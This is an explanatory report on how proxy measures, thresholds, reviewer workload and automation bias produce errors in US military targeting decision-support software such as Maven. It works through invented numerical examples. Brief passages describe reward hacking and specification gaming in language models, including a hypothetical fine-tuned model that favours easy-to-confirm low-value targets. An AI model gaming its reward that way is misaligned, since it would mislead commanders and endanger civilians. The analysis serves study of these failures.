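# Proxy objectives and specification failures in military decision-support AI

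## Decision support in targeting and the gap between a measure and a goal

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends or ranks options, while a person formally makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance, wargaming and targeting (choosing what to attack and how). The US military's main platform of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and supports targeting. A Pentagon official said it has more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

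People build and judge decision-support software for targeting by things they can count, such as detection scores or targets produced per day. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. A specification failure is harm that arises because the stated objective, label or measure differs from that goal. It can happen even when the system does well by the measure.

### One target's path through the cycle

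Suppose an analyst suspects that a warehouse holds rockets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US manual for joint operations, describes how such a building becomes a target. The commander first issues objectives and priorities. The manual defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. NATO uses a wider definition, to which the United States has entered a formal reservation.

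In the next step, finding, a drone photographs the district and an image-recognition model scores each object by how closely it resembles a class in the training data. Someone has to set the threshold score above which the system reports a detection. Other software scores people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes systems that flag a person whose pattern of life (roughly, daily habits and movements) correlates with that of people already under suspicion. Such a score measures likeness to suspects and cannot show whether those suspects were really combatants. That requires ground truth, the independently established fact against which one checks an output.

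Data-fusion software combines the photograph with intercepted calls, radar tracks and older records. Palantir says that its commercial product MetaConstellation, for example, applies vision models to imagery and language-processing models to text, and alerts users when a condition they have set is met (cited in Wood, Robbins et al., *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026).

A proposal by an analyst or a system to target the warehouse is called a nomination. Analysts open an electronic folder on the building and, once the file meets a set standard, add the building to a list of candidates. Two checks follow. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the analysts have characterised the building correctly. In validation, a board decides whether the target fits the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. The Joint Chiefs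 of Staff make vetting optional and reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual civilian use, reasoning that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the riskiest cases. This is a reasonable use of scarce analysts, but it means that a target that looks routine may never get an outside check on its facts.

Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, and they are supposed to update it continuously. If a clinic has moved into a warehouse and nobody has recorded the move, every later step can be carried out correctly but still rely on false information.

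Approving targets involves a good deal of ranking, because commands usually nominate more than they can strike. Staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list and mark where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. Specialists match a weapon to each target and estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and civilian property. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how newer software would do much of this work. In their example, analysts receive a ranked target list with a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each entry. When a target prepares to move, an analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system returns a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added risk to civilians against the risk that the target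 escapes. Language models may write the summary that the commander and lawyer read. For strikes that could kill noncombatants, the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid a decision reached "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

Orders then go out, and crews confirm the target's identity and location before they strike. Assessors afterwards compare the damage with what planners predicted, again with some help from software. Targets that appear at short notice, such as a launcher on a road, go through a faster version of this process called dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. The same general intelligence standards apply, though staff may know less about the target when they attack it.

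### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something intervenes. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it, so Blanchard and Bruun call the risk indirect. The line between the two kinds of system can blur. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile system, which leaves the decision to engage to the operator in manual mode but engages the selected target by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

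The distinction matters for policy because the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. The directive's defenders can say that decision support already leaves the decision to a human, which is what the rules on autonomy aim to secure. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the idea that these tools are benign aids. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice, they argue that the software already takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can displace human judgement in legally significant decisions. They seem right that the software takes part in selection, because a ranked list determines which buildings an officer looks at before the officer has decided anything. How far officers then defer to the list is an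 empirical question.

How a decision-support system fails also depends on its software. These systems date from the 1970s, when engineers wrote the rules by hand as decision trees. Developers now mostly train models on data, and Wood and colleagues object to the catch-all term "AI" because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. An image detector may mistake a bus for a launcher, while a language model can present wrong information confidently and make up a justification for it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists the latter hazard in its 2025 review of military decision support.

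### What the measures stand in for

The goal of targeting is to gain military advantage within the law. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, imposes three relevant duties. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing means that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

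None of this has a unit of measurement. There is no scale for "excessive", and what is feasible depends on the time and sensors available. Military advantage is hardly easier to measure. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, states that a target matters only to the extent that it enables enemy capabilities the commander must affect. Somebody therefore has to choose substitutes that can be counted, and this happens at three levels.

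### Three levels of objective

The lowest level is the quantity on which developers train a model. For a classifier that answers yes or no, this is commonly the cross-entropy loss. Let *y* be 1 if human annotators labelled an image "launcher" and 0 if they did not, and let *p* be the model's estimated probability that it shows a launcher. The loss on that image is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

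and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the images. Two things follow. The model learns what annotators called a launcher, mistakes included. And unless engineers add weights, a bus confidently scored as a launcher costs exactly as much as a launcher confidently scored as a bus, although the law and the commander would both price those errors differently.

Next comes the score by which a buyer accepts the product. Say a detector examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and flags 120, of which 80 really are launchers. Four terms describe the result:

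| Term | Meaning | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Share of real targets in the whole population examined | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of detections or nominations that are correct | 80 of 120, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of real targets that the system finds | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-targets that the system wrongly flags | 40 of 900, or 4.4% |

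All four numbers describe the same afternoon's work, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the 4.4% while a critic could truthfully report that one flag in three was wrong. Lowering the threshold finds more launchers but usually flags more buses too. A contract that specifies only recall therefore rewards a low threshold. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, so a score measured on a test range may not hold in a city.

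The highest level is the count by which people judge a unit or campaign. The U.S. Air Force separates measures of performance, which record what its own forces did (100 combat sorties flown, 98% of ordnance delivered), from measures of effectiveness, which track changes in the enemy's situation (an arms factory delivers nothing for 48 hours). The number of targets produced per day, the sort of figure officials have given for Maven, is a measure of performance.

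Air Force doctrine gives an example of a misleading measure from the 1991 Gulf War. Early strikes on key nodes cut off Iraq's electricity, as planners wanted, with little destruction of civilian power infrastructure. But the customary measure was generating capacity, which still looked substantial. Partly for that reason, later missions destroyed many power plants, which hampered civilian recovery after the war. In the words of the doctrine, numbers can "take on a life of their own". The account is short and retrospective, and it gives the measure as only part of the cause, but it is an admission by the institution involved. The case did not involve AI. It resembles Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

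A model can do well at one of the three levels and badly at another. It may reach a very low training loss on poor labels, or pass its acceptance test and then supply a headquarters that wants more target nominations than its lawyers can read.

Reward misspecification means that the signal used to train or reward a system is wrong. The term is literal in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. Most targeting software does not learn this way. Detectors learn from labelled examples, and a target database does not learn at all. Language models are the main exception, since developers commonly fine-tune them on scores from human or automated graders. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who note that Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of Maven, imagine fine-tuning that accidentally favours low-value targets because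 they are easy to confirm. Their case is hypothetical. Researchers have seen this type of failure in experiments with advanced models, but their memo gives no example from a fielded targeting system. When a headquarters praises units for their target counts, "reward" is an analogy, because staff officers know what the count is for and can object to it.

### Four ways to go wrong

A bad strike can have causes other than a bad objective. Four questions, applied here to the warehouse example, help distinguish the possible causes.

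| Failure | Question to ask | The warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong objective | Would perfect performance on the stated measure still have allowed the harm? | Annotators labelled every building with trucks outside as a rocket store |
| Right objective, weak model | Would a more accurate model have avoided it? | The detector takes water pipes for rockets in unfamiliar terrain |
| Stale or false data | Did the system handle its inputs properly when the inputs were untrue? | The records still show a depot where a clinic now stands |
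| Objective pursued as intended, but unacceptable to others | Would the people who set the objective set it again, knowing the result? | The commander knew of the families next door and accepted their deaths |

A specification failure, in the strict sense, occurs only when a system's objective differs from what its makers intended. If the makers intended the objective but others find it unacceptable, better engineering will not solve the problem. The two cases can look identical from outside, and telling them apart requires evidence of intent, such as orders, approved thresholds or testimony.

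Data, specification and generalisation failures can overlap. A database with no rule on how old an entry may be has a data problem, and arguably a specification problem too, because nobody required entries to be current. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish specification gaming, where overseers reward a subtly mismatched objective, from goal misgeneralisation, where a correct goal carries over badly to new conditions. Their example of misgeneralisation is a system that learns to give advice "coherent with existing doctrine" and then fails against irregular tactics. This could equally be classed as a wrong objective, since coherence with doctrine was only a proxy for good advice.

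Outcome figures alone are not enough to distinguish between the four rows of the table. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in targeting in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. These findings count against a promise of fewer casualties, but they are compatible with all four rows and with changes in the war unrelated to software.

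### Deference, distrust and tempo

Because a person decides whether to strike after seeing the system's output, any of these failures can occur without causing harm. Whether they cause harm depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, more than the system's accuracy warrants. Reliance on the absence of an alert is easier to overlook. An officer who sees no civilians marked on a screen may conclude that there are none, when the system failed to detect them. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that is as good as or better than the alternative. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study that compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, treats both as risks of military decision support. The two require different remedies, and a warning that reduces one could worsen the other.

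Operational tempo, the rate at which a force must make and carry out decisions, affects both. A reviewer with 20 nominations in an eight-hour shift has 24 minutes for each, while a reviewer with 240 has two. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, according to the same study. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* cites media reports that Maven was a key enabler of the sustained high-tempo targeting in that campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Commanders could use the time saved to think longer about each strike, but they could equally use it to order more strikes, and it is impossible to tell which from the delivery time alone.

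## Theory: how wrong measures and weak review combine

A poor measure does more harm when review is also weak, because the measure causes more mistakes and reviewers catch fewer of them. A headquarters under pressure to find more targets can end up with both problems. Economics, statistics and queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) help explain how the two interact, but they cannot show how often this happens in war.

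### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern is liable to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Its example is a regulator who cares about a goal *G* but can see only a proxy *M*, and so keeps every case where *M* reaches some threshold. An officer who works through everyone above a certain suspicion score does the same. The targeting examples below are invented unless a source is named.

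In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Choosing people with high scores favors errors that raise the score as well as real involvement, so the people at the top of a suspicion list are, on average, less involved than their scores suggest. If involvement and error are independent and follow bell curves, and the variance of involvement is three times that of the error, a person's expected involvement is three-quarters of their score, with both measured from the average. This gap appears even when nobody manipulates the scores, and only a perfect proxy avoids it. It is also the easiest variant to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about artificial agents, recommends Bayes' rule, which here means discounting each score according to the known size of the error.

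Extremal failures occur when a relationship holds over the range analysts have observed but breaks down beyond it. Suppose that among captured fighters, those who phoned more people held higher ranks. An analyst who then ranks a whole city by number of contacts may find taxi dispatchers and doctors at the top. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible reasons for such a breakdown. The model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve, or conditions may differ at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit.

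Causal failures come from the regulator's own actions. Radio traffic may be a fair guide to how well an enemy headquarters can coordinate its units. If a force jams the radios, traffic falls, but the enemy may switch to couriers and coordinate as well as before. The force's own headquarters can also change a measure directly, for instance by counting one compound as five targets.

In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims, such as an enemy or a subordinate, exploits the measure. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), an essay by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a training exercise in which a role-player left a hotel by a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise. The surveillance software gave that camera feed a lower priority, and an analyst later recognised the person's uneven gait by rewinding the footage. When a subordinate exploits the measure,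 Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. For example, a unit praised for the number of targets it nominates might split one compound into five nominations. The failure would be causal rather than adversarial if headquarters split the compound itself.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of these categories, objects that "adversarial" is too broad and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was describing. The second objection matters in practice because a commander whose top-ranked targets keep falling short of their scores may suspect that somebody is gaming the score, when ordinary noise would explain it.

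How much harm selection does depends on the shape of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. But if very large errors are common enough that the error distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. This analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal, an assumption that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, they still find a "benign" result, in which the proxy becomes less informative at the top but raising the selection threshold continues to increase the average value of the goal among the selected cases. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which raising the threshold drives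 that average towards the goal's minimum.

In targeting, a rare but enormous error might come from a database that merges two people with the same name and gives a shopkeeper a commander's record. If such merges outnumber the real commanders with equally incriminating records, the highest-ranked names are the least reliable, and a stricter threshold increases the share of people wrongly selected. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

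### From rewards to classifiers

Recent work on language models gives reward misspecification an exact definition. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write *r*\* for what developers really want from an output and *r̃* for the reward used in training. The reward is misspecified if it fails to rank outputs in the order that *r*\* would. Their hypothesis is that three forces turn this mismatch into failures:

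- **Compression:** Developers reduce many considerations to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn the same score.
- **Amplification:** Training searches hard for high-scoring outputs and finds the places where the reward is wrong.
- **Co-adaptation:** The model and its evaluator adjust to each other and can settle on shared blind spots.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen without strategic behavior by the model. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a reward model may learn to give higher scores to longer answers. Selecting answers by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

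Only part of this carries over to a classifier that scores people or buildings. Compression carries over, because the label "militant" covers both a commander and a man who once lent a cousin his phone. A trained classifier does not search for high-scoring outputs, but its users do something similar when they score an entire population and act on the highest scores. Co-adaptation requires a feedback loop, which exists if a force retrains the software on its own past approvals. The definition also leaves out the choice of threshold. A classifier could rank everyone in the right order and still cause harm because somebody set the threshold badly.

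A classifier's weak point is often its label. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, cites British software for detecting welfare fraud. Its designers labeled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. High accuracy on that label doesn't show that the software detects fraud.

Coston proposes a statistical test for this problem. After calibrating the model to each label, the test compares its average loss on an acceptable stand-in label with that on something the model should not be predicting. The model passes only if its loss on the acceptable label is clearly lower. For a suspicion score, the test could check whether the score predicts confirmed membership of an armed group better than it predicts being a young man from a particular district. In Coston's university admissions example, the model passed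 for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive, and the model may not work in a new setting even if it passes. The test also needs trustworthy records of at least one acceptable outcome, which a force at war may not have.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real system. Software scores 100,000 people, of whom 2%, or 2,000, are real targets. At a strict threshold it has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It therefore lists 1,800 of the real targets and 980 of the 98,000 other people, which makes 2,780 names. In general,

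precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate),

which here gives 65%. A 1% false-positive rate sounds like a guarantee that nearly every name is right, but non-targets outnumber targets 49 to 1. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical version, in which a disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has the same 1% false-positive rate. Only about 9% of those who test positive are ill. If the base rate in the targeting example were 0.5% instead of 2%, precision would fall to 31% with no change in the software.

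Now suppose headquarters wants more targets and loosens the threshold. Recall rises to 95% and the false-positive rate to 3%. The list grows to 4,840 names, of which 1,900 are right and 2,940 wrong, so precision falls to 39%. Of the 2,060 added names, only 100 are right.

Reviewers check every name before approval, and their total hours are fixed. They have about 463 hours, enough for 10 minutes a name on the strict list but only 5.7 minutes on the loose one. Assume that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a false name catches it with probability

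1 − exp(−*t*/10).

Each minute of checking then catches fewer errors than the one before. The catch rate is 63% at 10 minutes and 44% at 5.7. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model office work with a more general version of this curve, which allows for errors that no amount of review will find. The constant of 10 minutes is arbitrary, but there is some evidence that review gets worse when reviewers have less time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours allotted to each application. Afterwards they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

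Finally, suppose that deference to the software halves the catch rate. The halving is also an assumption. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that measured deference varies with the accuracy of the advice, among other things. The table gives the number of false names that reviewers approve.

| | Reviewers judge independently | Deference halves the catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict threshold: 2,780 names, 10 minutes each | about 360 | about 670 |
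| Loose threshold: 4,840 names, 5.7 minutes each | about 1,655 | about 2,298 |

Loosening the threshold alone adds about 1,295 false approvals, and deference alone adds about 310. Together they bring the total to 2,298, more than the roughly 1,965 expected if the effects simply added up. Deference adds a false approval only when a reviewer would otherwise have caught the false name, and the longer list raises the number of such catches from about 620 to about 1,285.

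The joint effect is still smaller than the product of the two separate effects. Loosening multiplies false approvals by 4.6 and deference multiplies them by 1.86, which together would give about 3,080 false approvals, more than the 2,940 false names on the list. Hurried reviewers already miss over half of the false names, so deference can increase their misses by a smaller proportion.

A headquarters that watched its rejection rate would be misled. Without deference, reviewers reject 22% of the strict list and 27% of the loose one, so moving from the strict list to the loose one makes review look tougher even though false approvals more than quadruple.

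### Which assumptions matter

The more-than-additive result depends on rushed reviewers still catching a reasonable share of false names. If the catch rate at 5.7 minutes were below about 21%, they would catch fewer false names on the loose list than on the strict one. Deference would then add less harm after loosening than before, so the joint effect would be less than additive. This could happen if a useful check takes a minimum amount of time, for example if it takes eight minutes just to open the file and find the original imagery. It could also happen if reviews become extremely short. At the roughly 20 seconds one source described in the Israeli reporting quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*, the formula gives a catch rate of 3%.

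The less-than-multiplicative result would reverse only if reviewers caught a larger share of the false names on the loose list than on the strict one. This is conceivable, because people find common things more easily than rare ones. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review experiments on visual search, including simulated baggage screening. Making the target rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. False names make up 35% of the strict list and 61% of the loose one, so reviewers might be more alert to them on the loose list. But they would have to find errors about 1.7 times as fast to make up for the lost time. In several of the visual search experiments, the effect appeared only when participants learned whether their answers were right.

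Deference may also grow with workload, though the example holds it constant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex. If deference removed three-quarters of the catch rate on the loose list instead of half, false approvals would reach about 2,620, and the combined effect would exceed the sum of the separate effects by even more.

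The assumption that reviewers never reject a real target does not affect the count of false approvals, but dropping it could reverse the conclusion about deference. Suppose that independent reviewers wrongly rejected 20% of the real targets on the strict list, or 360 people, and that deference halved those mistakes too. Deferential reviewers would approve 180 more real targets but also make 310 more false approvals. Someone who thought a missed target more than 1.7 times as bad as a false approval would prefer deferential reviewers.

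The assumption that the software and the reviewer err independently is probably the least realistic. They often consult the same records, and rereading a wrong record won't help. Suppose that half of the false names come from shared errors and that reviewers never defer to the software. False approvals then come to 670 on the strict list and 2,298 on the loose one, the same as when deference halves the catch rate. An investigator with only these totals could not tell whether the reviewers had trusted the software too much or had checked it conscientiously against the same bad data. If all the errors were shared, reviewers would catch no false names, whether or not they deferred.

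The example also gives each name equal time, which a sensible reviewer would not do. Bartolucci and Vivo work out the best policy for a busy team, which is to skip any output whose perceived risk of error is below *θ*/(*κK*), where *θ* is the cost of a unit of review time, *κ* measures how quickly review finds errors and *K* is the cost of an error that escapes. When the queue grows, *θ* rises and more outputs go through unchecked. This produces something like complacency without any psychological bias. In one of their worked cases, a riskier mix of outputs creates enough congestion to raise the cut-off from about 11% to 33%, even though more of the outputs then warrant review.

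Selective checking can still help a lot if the signs of risk are reliable. If reviewers could judge each of the 2,060 added names correctly in one minute, the other names would still get 9.3 minutes each, and false approvals would be about 390 instead of 1,655. But if the sign of risk is the software's own confidence score, reviewers will skip the false names with the highest scores.

### Missing feedback

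All these calculations require knowing which names are false, and a force may never find out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A common response is to train and test a model only on cases with known outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that this can be highly misleading when people then use the model on everyone.

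The problem is worse in targeting, because a strike does not necessarily reveal who the person was. In the loose-list example, independent reviewers approve 3,555 names, of which 1,900 are right. If the force strikes all 3,555 and counts each one as correct unless somebody proves otherwise, its measured precision is 100%, but its true precision is 53%. If developers then retrain the software on these records, 1,655 people who were not targets become examples of targets. Recall also remains unknown, because nobody checks the rejected names or looks for the 100 real targets that the software never listed.

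Routine damage assessment may not correct this. According to the encyclopedia entry *Battle damage assessment*, guidance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff calls for assessors to determine whether the weapon had the desired effect on the target, how far the effect extended and whether there was collateral damage to report. They can conclude that a strike had the desired effect because it destroyed the house, even if the wrong family lived there. Checking for collateral damage could expose the mistake, but only if the assessors recognise the dead as civilians.

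Statistical corrections exist, but they need assumptions that are hard to defend in war. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded data, selection must be unrelated to the true outcome, and every type of case must have some chance of selection. Officers often act on knowledge that is not in the file, which can violate the first condition. The second is also hard to meet, because no lawful force would strike a sample of unsuspected people to find out who they were.

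Another approach uses expert agreement in place of the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines the risks and opportunities of doing so. One risk in targeting is that officers may agree because they have all deferred to the same score.

### The triage trap

Talbert's "triage trap" concerns options that disappear before human review, whereas in the cases so far the reviewer has at least seen the names in question. The software searches the imagery, ranks what it finds and presents a single building as the best target for the commander to approve or reject. Other targets, other explanations of the same evidence and the option of not striking may never reach the commander. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a person can see the alternatives but gives too much weight to the machine's choice.

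The two problems need different remedies. Training officers to be sceptical may reduce automation bias, but it cannot bring back an option they don't know exists. In the invented example, unlimited review time would eliminate false approvals but would not restore anything the software had left out. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require that systems show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or their own uncertainty, even at some loss of speed. The Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University similarly argues that when a system ranks and narrows options, it constrains human judgement even if operators keep the authority to decide. It adds that as systems gain autonomy, human influence shifts towards the people who design and authorise them.

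Talbert's evidence consists mostly of illustrations, and narrowing is harder to distinguish from automation bias than the essay suggests. If an officer can open the full list with two clicks but never does, it is hard to tell whether the software has removed the alternatives or the officer has ignored them. One could test this by showing officers the discarded options. If their decisions improve, narrowing was at least part of the problem, but if they still follow the recommendation when it is wrong, automation bias is the more likely explanation.

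Narrowing also predates AI, since staff officers have always decided what a commander sees, and Talbert accepts that the institutional pressures are long-standing. Human staffs can leave out the right answer too, but a commander can ask them what other options they considered, whereas software may keep no readable record of what it filtered out. Narrowing also makes the feedback problem worse, because nobody learns whether a discarded option would have been better.

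### When a faster system frees time for review

A good reply to much of this is that people have more time to think if software does the searching and file preparation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reasons that a system able to sift far more intelligence than an analyst would reduce unintended casualties, if more intelligence means better decisions, and provided that the system avoids frequent false positives without missing relevant intelligence. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) argues that as machine prediction becomes cheaper, good data and human judgement become more valuable. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions, however much AI tools speed up the work that comes before.

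Suppose that, in the invented example, faster preparation doubles the hours available for review. If headquarters keeps the strict threshold, each name gets 20 minutes and false approvals fall from about 360 to 133. If it loosens the threshold, each name gets 11.5 minutes and false approvals rise to about 930, even though reviewers spend more time on each name than before. To bring false approvals back to 360 with the looser threshold, reviewers would need 21 minutes per name, or about 3.7 times the original hours.

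Reviewers therefore get more time per name only if review hours grow faster than the list. Even then, false approvals fall only if the extra time prevents more of them than the added false names cause. Under the catch formula used here, if the number of false names triples, reviewers need 11 more minutes per name to keep false approvals from rising.

Bartolucci and Vivo state a related condition for any team that uses AI drafts, that review time plus the expected time spent later on errors that escape review must be less than the time needed to do the task by hand. Even then, waits may get longer, because an occasional long repair holds up every task behind it. In their illustration, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of outputs come back for lengthy repairs, which brings the average to 51 minutes. The AI route still produces longer waits unless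 the team is already busy, with more than about 0.76 tasks arriving per hour.

This way of counting saved labour works badly for mistaken strikes, because a person killed in error cannot ask reviewers to correct it. If nobody investigates, the headquarters records no time spent on repairs, and the software appears to save more labour than it would in an office where customers complain.

Naito's model adds growth over time. The review load, which is the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, must stay within the reviewers' capacity. If load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, load eventually exceeds capacity. If load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito limits the argument to institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how much outsiders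 submit. A targeting headquarters usually has more control. In missile defence the enemy sets the pace, but in a planned campaign the headquarters chooses the threshold and can decide how much of the saved time goes to review.

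## Official records: what targeting programmes count and reward

The reports that superiors require probably influence how a headquarters uses the time that software saves. Public records on Maven mostly give figures for speed, staff, users and targets struck, and contain far less about how often nominations were wrong.

### Maven's productivity claims

The best-known claim for Maven is that 20 people using it can do targeting work that took about 2,000 in 2003. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers look for possible targets, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. In the later stages, these units fire live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps, using roughly 20 people, matched the performance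 of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

The study does not define "performance", which could mean targets processed per hour or the time from detection to strike. It also does not compare how many wrong nominations the two cells made. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, watched one exercise in June 2023 and left out operational details because the system was in use. Practice targets are also an easier test than a war in which the enemy hides among civilians. CSET states the claim more firmly in its 2026 review, writing that 20 soldiers "accomplished" the work in 2022.

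A large saving is still plausible, because before Maven, army fire-support staff had no easy access to satellite imagery and requested permissions and matched munitions by hand. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting, which is a better test than software milestones. Probasco recommends that leaders hold innovators to measures of effectiveness rather than measures of performance. Under the Air Force's definitions, though, efficient targeting is itself a measure of performance, because it describes what the force does and not what happens to the enemy.

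Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split that work evenly, with one person per decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Palantir itself claims a larger gain, but its figures are harder to follow. In a Bloomberg interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the Iran war, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks, and that Palantir was making soldiers "50 times more productive than the adversary". Taken literally, the planning figures imply that labour per target fell by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600, while the "50 times" claim is a comparison with the adversary,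 for whom Sankar gave no figures. His 2003 staffing figure also differs from Probasco's 2,000 people, perhaps because the two describe different jobs.

Official figures for speed are similarly vague. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the next page, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. These may be different tasks, but Stanley does not explain when either measurement starts or stops. The testimony also reports a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in daily consumption of AI data. It gives no error rate or figure for civilian harm, yet Stanley told Congress that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend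 it to three million users.

### The "AI-first" strategy and its measures

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) names seven lead projects. One of them, Agent Network, covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so Hegseth's measures for AI projects also apply to targeting software.

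| Measure | Use |
| --- | --- |
| Deployment velocity and operational cycle time | Monthly reports on the lead projects to the deputy secretary |
| System usage and mission impact | The main basis for future funding decisions |
| Fielding of the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release | A primary criterion for buying models |
| Model "objectivity", with benchmarks due in 90 days | A primary criterion for buying models |

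The 30-day limit is the only one of these with a target value. Depending on what officials decide to count, "mission impact" could cover correct identification and civilian harm, or it could just as well mean more strikes per day. Usage is much easier to count, but it can mislead. Probasco describes how soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop in accuracy. That was good judgement, but under a simple usage measure it would count against the software's funding and perhaps against the unit.

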